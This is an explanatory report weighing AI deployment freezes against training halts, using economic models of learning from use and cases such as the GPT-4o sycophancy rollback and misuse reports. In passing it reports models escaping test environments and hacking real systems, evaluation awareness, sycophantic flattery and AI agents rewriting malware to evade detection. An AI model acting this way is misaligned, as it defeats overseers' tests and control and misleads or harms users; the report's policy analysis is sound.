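# What an AI deployment freeze would cost in real-world feedback and societal adaptation

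## Iterative deployment and the two kinds of halt

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly release them in steps, each somewhat stronger than the last, and use their experience with one model to design the safeguards of the next. This is usually called iterative deployment. Its defenders argue that public use exposes failures that testing misses, and that small steps give society time to adjust. Others think these steps lead to danger, and since 2023 researchers and campaigners have called for various kinds of halt.

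A deployment freeze stops companies from releasing new models to the public, but doesn't by itself stop them from training models or using them internally. A training halt stops the training of models more capable than those that exist. Existing models can stay in use unless they are restricted separately. Even specialists have confused the two. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, reports that the participants could not agree on what they meant by a pause.

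### From training to general release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes the stages of development in unusual detail. In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text until it predicts such text well. Post-training then turns the raw network into an assistant that behaves as the developer wants. Testing happens alongside training. Anthropic took snapshots of the model at several points, tested one version that had no safeguards, and gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, to probe for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control.

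Internal deployment comes next, when a developer uses a model for its own work, before or without any release. Early signs of Mythos Preview's strength worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided against general release, which would have made the model available to any customer. Anthropic's restricted release in April gave access only to selected outside organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

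Anthropic released two models in the same class to the public on 9 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). This first public sale came fifteen weeks after the first wide use inside the company. Monitoring continues after release. Developers now combine safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages so that the failure of any one does less damage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

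A training halt stops this sequence at the start, before pretraining. A deployment freeze stops it near the end, before general release, and its drafters would have to decide whether restricted release could continue. A company or regulator can also intervene between these points, by limiting internal deployment or by requiring a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to develop more capable ones.

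Anthropic took several of these measures in the autumn of 2026, and press coverage conflated them. Despite its headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a delay in training: the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and would try out a 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that existing models stayed on sale. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

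### Training on or off, releases on or off

Training and new releases can each continue or stop, which gives four combinations.

| Training | New releases | Evidence that still comes in | Risk that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Tests, internal use and public use of each new model | Misuse and accidents with ever stronger models, inside and outside the company |
| On | Off | Tests and internal use of new models; public use of older ones only | Theft, internal accidents and automated AI research with models the public has never used; misuse of older models |
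| Off | On | Public use and laboratory study of existing models, including finished ones that go on sale later | Misuse of existing models, some of it with better tools |
| Off | Off | Public use of models already on sale; laboratory study of every model that exists | Misuse of models on sale; theft or internal misuse of finished models that the company holds back |

None of these combinations involves withdrawing a model that people already use. A withdrawal is harsher because it immediately ends the evidence from current use and breaks whatever customers have built on the model. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*.

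A deployment freeze reduces the evidence from real-world use only slightly at first, because models already on sale stay on sale and people keep finding their faults. The loss grows as developers improve their unreleased models, while the public has experience only with much older ones.

Developers would still learn about the new models from tests and from their own staff, sometimes a lot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic acknowledged finding the model's most worrying behaviour only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review had missed it. That discovery did not require a public release. But an AI company's staff are a narrow sample of users, and presumably few of them try to use the models for fraud.

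A freeze also leaves in place the dangers of unreleased models. Johnson recalled that in the summer of 2026, several companies' models escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real-world systems. Thieves can also try to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run.

Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, criticised this combination. He favoured a global pause in principle but feared that a campaign for one might end in "totally mis-aimed regulation", such as "restrictions on deploying large language models but not on training them". The most cautious people might then leave AI development while the least cautious raced ahead. Karnofsky gave the example in a parenthesis and did not argue for it separately, but his view of the risks of training partly explains it. If a model's weights got out, he reasoned,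 others might later find ways to make that model more dangerous, so even training a slightly bigger model than the current best adds to the risk. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) His objection is a good one against a freeze meant to prevent theft or loss of control, but it is much weaker against one meant to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, because most of the danger in that case comes from public access.

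If a halt stopped training but allowed releases, people would keep learning about existing models but would learn nothing about stronger ones. Companies could still sell models they had finished before the halt, and developers could make older models somewhat more capable with better fine-tuning and new tools. If the halt also stopped releases, finished but unreleased models would stay inside the companies, where staff could study them and, unless the rules forbade internal deployment, use them in their work.

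### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

OpenAI has made the fullest case for iterative deployment, in documents from 2022, 2023 and 2025. The earliest, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), drew on nearly two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and later models. The company wrote that deployment had improved its understanding "far more than would have been possible through research alone". It had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but ended up stopping hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

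Past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of text GPT-3 could produce. A pilot study then showed that such limits had little effect on violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI also found that academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing.

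This is real evidence, but it comes from a company describing its own product, and OpenAI did not work out which of these problems a better test could have caught. GPT-3 also began as a private beta, and OpenAI had only recently ended the waiting list when it published these lessons. Much of what it learned from deployment therefore came from a controlled group of users, under conditions closer to a restricted release than to selling a model to anyone who wants it.

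OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made the argument more general. The company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training and before public release, yet it held that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It added that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from the same year, focused on that adjustment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) It argued that a gradual transition lets people and institutions experience the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low, and reduces the chance that humanity gets only one attempt. OpenAI also said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment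 if the harms came to outweigh the benefits.

These documents bundle together three claims that could turn out true or false independently of one another.

The most modest claim is that use reveals failures. Economists and engineers would call this learning from use, which means finding out about harm through actual adoption, as opposed to laboratory learning, which relies on tests that need no public adoption. Checking the claim requires comparing what came to light after release with what the developer knew before, and then asking whether internal deployment or a restricted release would have exposed the same fault. Tests have a particular weakness called evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. This can make its behaviour in the laboratory a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

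A bolder claim is that deploying models gives early warning of larger dangers. This holds only if the small failures of present models resemble the large failures of later ones. Even if a company learned a great deal about medical spam from its customers, it could still learn almost nothing about how a much stronger model might evade the company's control.

Another claim is that using AI systems lets institutions learn to adapt to them. Societal adaptation here means changes outside the AI system that reduce the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. For example, a school might redesign its exams, or a bank might stop accepting a voice on the telephone as proof of identity. The claim is hard to test because the effect of use is hard to separate from the effect of time. Institutions might adapt because they handle each new model, or simply because they have had more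 years to make changes.

### The assumption of continuous progress

*How we think about safety and alignment*, published by OpenAI in 2025, explains that the doctrine depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress works that way, experience with today's systems teaches little directly, and the sensible course is to practice for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

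The three claims depend on this assumption to different degrees. Users can find faults in a model whatever its successor looks like. Early warning depends almost entirely on continuity between models, and institutional learning depends on it partly, since habits that people form around one model help only if the next is not too different. OpenAI conceded some of this. It called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and it foresaw cases in which it might limit a model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed.

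Progress can also be smooth on average and still jump in one skill. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in capabilities than most previous releases, with gains above the earlier trend, and cited its cyber skills as the main reason for keeping it from the public. A deployment freeze could make the jumps larger for the public. If training continued during the freeze, several generations of progress would arrive at once when it ended. Astral Codex Ten summarised a similar objection to a training halt, which is that computer hardware would keep improving during the halt and progress would then come in one leap.

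### What the 2023 open letter asked for

The best-known call for a halt was about training. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories criticised the race to develop and deploy ever more powerful systems, but they did not ask for a pause in deployment. OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that independent review before training future systems might become important at some point, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

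Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the proposal did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market. It suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. Under the letter's terms, OpenAI could therefore keep widening access to GPT-4, which it was then offering to paying ChatGPT subscribers. In the same week as the letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy requested something much closer to a deployment freeze when it asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases.

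The letter's signatories and OpenAI both wanted society to have time to adapt, but disagreed about how. OpenAI wanted people to adapt to each new model as it was released, while the signatories wanted a long "AI summer" in which people would live with the models they had and enjoy the benefits. By July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved some way towards the signatories' position. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a security breach during a cybersecurity evaluation had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI development to give society enough time to "harden" around new capabilities.

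## Economic models of learning from use and learning in the laboratory

In two economic papers, much of the disagreement between OpenAI and the signatories of the 2023 letter comes down to one assumption about how people learn of harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that evidence of harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and concludes that society should adopt it slowly. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that evidence arrives only through use, and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

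Both papers are about how widely society should adopt AI. They can represent a deployment freeze as a period of zero adoption of a new AI model, but they can't represent a training halt. Gans quotes the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause in training, and then describes it as a call for "a pause on AI adoption". His model therefore leaves out the dangers of training, which have to be added separately.

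### Gans's two periods

Gans models a planner, in effect a regulator with full control, who chooses how widely society uses a technology in each of two periods. Adoption, x, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). In each period, full adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage d. Since d is larger than b, the planner would never knowingly use a harmful technology. The planner initially puts the probability of harm at µ and discounts second-period gains by a factor δ, which is below 1.

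Gans gives no numerical example, so the values used here, b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, are illustrative and are not estimates about AI. A planner who could not learn would compare the benefit b with the expected damage µd and adopt if µ were below b/d, or 0.25.

If the technology is harmful, the planner receives a signal of harm with a probability equal to first-period adoption, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm and zero adoption reveals nothing. A safe technology never produces this signal. When no signal arrives, the planner therefore lowers µ, its estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful, and lowers it further the higher adoption was. For example, if µ starts at 0.3 and half of society adopts without any sign of harm, µ falls to about 0.18.

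Suppose first that adoption is reversible. If the planner releases the technology to everyone, the expected first-period result is b − µd. With probability 1 − µ it then proves safe, and the planner keeps it for another period. Otherwise the planner withdraws it and gains nothing more. The whole plan is worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

which is positive as long as µ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). In the example this limit is about 0.39, well above the 0.25 that applies without learning. At µ = 0.3 the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so release is worth 0.43. The early loss is the price of finding out.

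(The January 2024 manuscript prints the bottom of that fraction as d − δb, which would raise the limit to 0.61. This must be a misprint, because at µ = 0.5 Gans's own payoff comes to −0.55. The error doesn't touch the argument, and the abstract of Gans's published version (2025) draws the same conclusion.)

Partial release does badly when adoption is reversible. At µ = 0.3, releasing to half of society is worth only about 0.13. Below 22% adoption, the absence of observed harm is too weak a signal to change the planner's decision, so the release has a downside but no benefit. Gans's public advice was milder than this. His commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. A model supports that advice only if adoption is irreversible or the signal grows quickly with the first few users.

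### When nobody can undo a release

Now suppose that adoption can rise but never fall. A full release still tells the planner whether the technology is harmful, but by then society is stuck with it. The value of releasing to a share x in the first period becomes

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The left-hand part is the planner's expected payoff from adopting x now and everything later without learning anything. The right-hand part is the value of learning, which is zero at x = 0, because nobody has learned anything, and at x = 1, because adoption is already complete and nobody is left to protect.

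At µ = 0.2 the best first release reaches about 69% of society and is worth 0.43, against 0.38 for a full release. Below µ = 0.15 the planner releases to everyone, and above about 0.286 to no one. At µ = 0.3 even the best partial release loses 0.07. (These figures come from Gans's payoff. The formulas printed in the manuscript would give 94% at µ = 0.2 and would allow some adoption up to µ = 0.33.)

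At µ = 0.3, the right decision changes from releasing to everybody to releasing to nobody solely because the planner can't take the technology back. This makes reversibility the most important condition in the model, and real releases vary widely in how far they meet it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

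Gans treats only the two extremes, while Acemoglu and Lensman use a probability of getting stuck, which they set at one half in their numerical example. Using that probability in the worked example at µ = 0.3 cuts the value of a full release from 0.43 to about 0.03. Releasing to three-quarters of society would be worth slightly more, at 0.05.

### What a laboratory would have to detect

Gans's model represents laboratory learning as a fixed probability, λ, that tests will find the harm without any public adoption. A freeze then means waiting one period, running the tests, and releasing the technology if they find no harm.

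Gans thinks his model cannot rank laboratory learning and learning from use in general, but its payoffs are enough to rank them in the example. If adoption is reversible, waiting lets the planner avoid the expected first-period loss, µd − b. But laboratory tests miss some harms, which society then suffers in the second period, and the expected loss from those misses is δµ(1 − λ)(d − b). At µ = 0.3, the avoided loss is 0.2 and the loss from misses is 0.81 times the miss rate, so waiting is better only if the tests catch the harm more than about 75% of the time.

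The required rate depends heavily on how worried the planner was initially. At µ = 0.35, it falls to about 58%. At µ = 0.2, waiting is worth less than immediate release even with a perfect laboratory (0.72 versus 0.92), because the planner expects to gain from the first period and can withdraw the technology if it goes wrong.

Irreversibility lowers the detection rate at which tests are worth waiting for. At µ = 0.3, where release on its own has a negative expected payoff, waiting for test results is worthwhile if the tests catch the harm more than 22% of the time. Testing can also run alongside a partial release, and better tests are then a reason to hold back an irreversible release for longer. At µ = 0.2, if the two sources of evidence are independent, a laboratory that catches half of all harms reduces the best first release from 69% of society to 37%. Once the detection rate passes about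 69%, the planner should release nothing until the tests are finished.

Gans summarises his results in a table that compares first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if learning were impossible. An optimistic planner is one who expects the benefit to exceed the damage.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
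| Laboratory learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

When adoption can be reversed, laboratory learning does not affect the planner's decision to adopt, because the planner will learn the same things either way. The decision depends only on whether the technology yields a net benefit now.

Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratories work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in the world. He doubts they work for harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a trial might show that AI makes students easier to demoralise but miss the new ways of learning that appear once every school has it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal Economic Policy's plain-language summary of his paper, applies the same reasoning to misinformation and jobs. It describes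 the case for a pause as "a case for learning about those harms" while the pause lasts.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a freeze without saying what people would study during it. The challenge is weaker for dangerous skills, such as the hacking ability that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview before any release. But Anthropic couldn't learn from laboratory tests how many criminals would use such a skill, or how quickly software companies would repair the flaws. Real detection rates therefore probably differ widely between harms, and evaluation awareness could lower them further.

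### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some can't switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

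Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely, at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. The planner can therefore learn about the risk while holding back adoption. The best path is gradual and usually convex, which means that adoption is slow at first and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

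In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance of a disaster at 20% and assume that one would take 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Their formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years at 2.6% and the first nine at 3.8%, partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so switching early would gain little.

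A better technology can take longer to spread because the damage it can do grows with its power, which makes an irreversible mistake more harmful. Fast growth also makes later output so valuable that a short delay hardly matters. But if the harm in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

These decades follow largely from the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years to become apparent, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast for AI. Under the same assumption, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would lower the estimated chance of disaster only from 20% to 19.6%. So although the model favours waiting, it gives almost no support to a short pause unless people do something during it to learn faster.

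Acemoglu and Lensman call their assumption about learning a simplification. They argue that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread, but concede that early adoption might help society learn, or might add to the danger, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans built his model on the possibility that early adoption helps society learn. The two papers agree on the logic but differ empirically on how much anyone can discover about a technology that the public isn't using.

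### Tests on a small public

A beta test, in which a developer gives a product to a limited group of users, falls between no release and general release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model beta testing in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first users and then flattens out, whereas in Gans's model it rises linearly with the number of users.

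This assumption changes the answer for a worried planner. In the example with µ = 0.5, a full release loses 0.55. If a test reveals the truth with a probability equal to the square root of the share of society taking part, a test on 5% of society has a 22% chance of doing so. It would cause about 0.05 in expected harm and bring an expected gain of about 0.10. A small test is therefore worth running even though general release would be reckless, and a freeze that also banned restricted release would give up the chance to gather this evidence.

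Guerreiro and colleagues recommend regulation in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or limit the developer to a test, then uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. They prefer this to taxing developers for expected harm, because developers tend to be more optimistic than the public and the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related result for a regulator who doesn't know how firms learn. It recommends both a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the scale of experiments.

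Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real case of beta testing, but it fits their model only loosely. In their model, testers are a random sample of identical households, so their experience is a good guide to everyone's. Anthropic hand-picked software maintainers, whose experience can show how well Mythos finds flaws but reveals little about how the general public would use or abuse it.

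They also model irreversible release crudely, by giving the second period no weight. Testing then has no value, so the regulator approves whatever looks beneficial at the start and bans the rest. But even if a test on 5% of society can't be undone, the other 95% remain unexposed. Gans's version, in which a partial release protects those it hasn't yet reached, is the better guide here.

Learning from use and learning with time can also work together. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both in a model where nobody can scale a technology back down. They point out that some side effects become visible only after a technology has been in wide use and enough time has passed, so neither a long freeze nor a rapid release would reveal them quickly. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a developer can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts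 as evidence comes in. They prove that it gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the developer knows or wants. In this model a deployment freeze is a speed limit of zero, and there is no reason to keep the limit there on a fixed schedule regardless of what people learn.

### Adding the risk of training

In the analysis so far, the technology already exists and the planner only decides who may use it. The debate about halts is also about the danger of making stronger models. To address that danger, this report adds the following extension to Gans's model, which is not part of his own work.

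Let h be the expected loss from training stronger models over the two periods, through theft, accidents inside the company or loss of control, measured in the same units as b. Let g be the expected benefit of those models. Assume for now that neither depends on whether the company releases the model it has already finished. The table uses µ = 0.3, reversible adoption and a laboratory that catches half of all harms, which together make a one-period freeze worth about 0.23. It also uses arbitrary values of h = 0.5 and g = 0.2.

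| | Release now | Freeze for one period |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Training halts | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Release beats the freeze by about 0.2 in both rows. Raising h to 5 would make both results in the upper row much worse, but it wouldn't change the gap between them. While training continues, its risk is the same under release and freeze, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Only a training halt removes that risk, and a halt is worthwhile whenever h is larger than g, whether or not models are released.

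This expresses in algebra Karnofsky's complaint about restricting deployment but not training. His fear concerns h, which a freeze does not change, while the fear of public misuse concerns µ and d.

The cancellation depends on h being the same either way, and there are several ways in which it might not be.

Revenue is the most obvious way release could raise h. If sales of a new model pay for training the next one, a freeze would slow training even if it applied only to release. In the example, the freeze is the better choice only if release adds more than about 0.2 to h, net of any extra benefit from stronger models. However, investors might keep paying for training during a freeze if they expected it to end.

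However, a freeze could bring the next model closer by freeing computing power for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026), which cites Joshua Gans, models an AI company that divides its chips between research on stronger models, safety research and customers. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". If customers had no new model to use, the company could move some of their share to research. Gan starts with 50% of the chips going to research and 45% to customers. Under his assumptions, moving ten percentage points from customers to research would make research about 10% faster.

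Release might also make training safer if users find faults that the developer then fixes in the next model. OpenAI argues this, and if it is right, a freeze increases h.

A catastrophe would also destroy whatever society hoped to gain later, so it can't simply be subtracted from the total. Suppose that training has a probability p of ending everything between the two periods. Release at µ = 0.3 means accepting a loss now to gain knowledge that is useful later, so a larger p makes it less attractive. At p = 0.1 release is still clearly better than a freeze, and the freeze becomes better only when p exceeds about one half.

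A training halt may also remove less risk than the table implies. Gan separates "state risk", which grows with each month that a model of a given strength is in use, from "step risk", which comes with each increase in capability, however slowly a company makes it. A temporary halt postpones the step risk, and the same steps will be safer when training resumes only if safety research has advanced in the meantime. Slowing down is worse in one respect, because it leaves the step risk unchanged and prolongs exposure at each level.

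### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, studies one technology that is either harmful or not. The technology may improve in their models, but whether it is harmful doesn't change, so anything learned in the first period still holds in the second. Frontier AI models, however, replace one another within months. Suppose the second period in the worked example belongs to a successor model, and the lesson from the first model carries over to it with some probability. Otherwise the successor has its own 30% chance of being harmful. Release at µ = 0.3 is then worthwhile only if the probability of carrying over is above about 43%. The economic argument therefore also depends on OpenAI's belief in continuous progress.

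Gans also argues that by the time a harm comes to light, developers may have taken their research on one design so far that switching to a safer one is impractical. He suggests that governments fund alternative designs in advance, and he returns to the choice between research paths in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024).

The planner in these models also always notices harm, acts on it and succeeds in stopping it. If any of these steps fails, society goes on using a harmful technology. In the example at µ = 0.3, a full release is worthwhile only if all three steps succeed together more than about 47% of the time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed 51% of the time and release is barely worthwhile. At 75% each, all three succeed only 42% of the time and it is no longer worthwhile. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the case for learning from use,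 since harms such as weaker schooling or political manipulation are slow to appear and hard to trace to a particular model. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for part of this by letting a product's early effects differ from its long-run effects.

Companies, rather than a planner, decide when to release models today, and they bear only some of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that such firms adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order, starting with sectors where the harm to others is greatest. They show that temporarily barring adoption in the most dangerous sectors can be better than leaving firms alone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of a single new AI generation. It calculates how long a company should delay general release to benefit those defending against attacks, and similarly finds that the company may choose a shorter delay because waiting costs it money.

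Waiting can help such defenders even if nobody learns anything about the model's harms, because people can use the time to reduce d. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still works when a technology becomes less dangerous over time, as it might through new laws or safety research. In the worked example with µ = 0.3, a one-period freeze that taught nobody anything would still be better than immediate release if it cut the damage from 4 to below about 1.7. That would be hard to achieve in one period, although patching software before criminals get a new hacking tool might achieve it.

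Gans notes that the less damage a technology can do, the less there is to gain from finding out whether it is harmful. Protective measures such as better cybersecurity therefore reduce the value of learning from use, though they still make release itself more attractive. If d were 3 from the start, full release at µ = 0.3 would be worth 0.73 instead of 0.43.

The model helps least with very large harms. However great the damage, the chance to learn never raises the acceptable probability of harm by more than a factor of 1 + δ, which is 1.9 in the example. If the damage were a thousand times the benefit, a planner who couldn't learn would accept a risk of 0.1%, and one who could learn would accept about 0.19%. If nobody survived the harm, the signal would come too late to be useful, and d would have to include everything people had lost. Gans wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and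 cybersecurity, which he regards as similar to the harms people feared from the internet.

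## What public use of AI models has revealed

The economic case for release depends on people noticing harm, tracing it to a model and stopping it, which can take days or years. OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update within about five days in April 2025. Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional and real characters, announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors that October, twenty months after the death of a 14-year-old user.

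### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. Many users complained, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI watched early use for two days, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

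About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI was unusually frank about the checks that failed.

The new version had done well in automated tests on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users rather than sycophancy. Some of the experts who chatted with the model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, although nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched the new version.

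People often defend learning from public use because it exposes rare failures. If a model goes wrong in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 1% chance of showing it, while 500 million people having one conversation each would encounter it about 500 times. Public use can also expose common failures that testing misses. Ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. The people in the A/B test had presumably encountered it too, but OpenAI was measuring whether they liked the model, so a larger test of the same kind would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

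Public use also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a more general danger, in which developers train a model on signals from the use of earlier ones, and those signals act as a reward that is hard to understand or control and can work against safety training. Data from use can therefore make the next model worse unless the developer has an independent way to check what behavior the data reward.

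OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good, and planned to have volunteers test some updates early and give direct feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but did not estimate how many users the update had harmed.

Little of this knowledge required a release to everyone. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems. A trial with volunteers is close to a restricted release. The public launch seems mainly to have embarrassed OpenAI into testing for a problem it already knew about. A deployment freeze might not have applied, because OpenAI was updating a model that had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. Anyone drafting a freeze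 would have to decide when an update counts as a new model.

### Misuse found by developers

Public use should be hardest to replace as a source of evidence about misuse, because laboratory tests can't show who will exploit a model or how. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from espionage to a network of fake dating apps.

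One group, which Anthropic linked to the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group also broke into companies that run hotel WiFi to reach guests' devices. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

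Criminals did similar things for money. Anthropic investigated several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them, using AI agents for nearly all of the work, took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software provider, then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

Anthropic's investigators found these operations, but the company gives few figures for how long that took. One attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks. In another case, attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a developer that needs even a day to detect such misuse will find it only after the theft. The victims were mostly organisations and the people whose records they held, and they may never have used Claude. Anthropic got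 information from these attacks, but outsiders suffered the early loss that Gans describes.

Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each case and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that skill at orchestrating AI agents now distinguishes high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. It updated its automated detection to reflect this.

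This is the strongest evidence here for learning from use. A laboratory probably wouldn't have predicted the attack through hotel WiFi, and the finding about orchestration came from watching hundreds of real offenders. But the attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models except one case of distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's outputs. Under a freeze, Anthropic would have kept learning from the misuse of any models already on sale. It might have learned less about how attackers approach stronger models, although those models' extra safeguards make it hard to tell whether attackers stayed away, failed or went undetected.

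OpenAI's latest misuse report, from 8 October 2026, is about propaganda. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research organisation that Russian operatives ran in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, and that a separate Iranian operation had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines.

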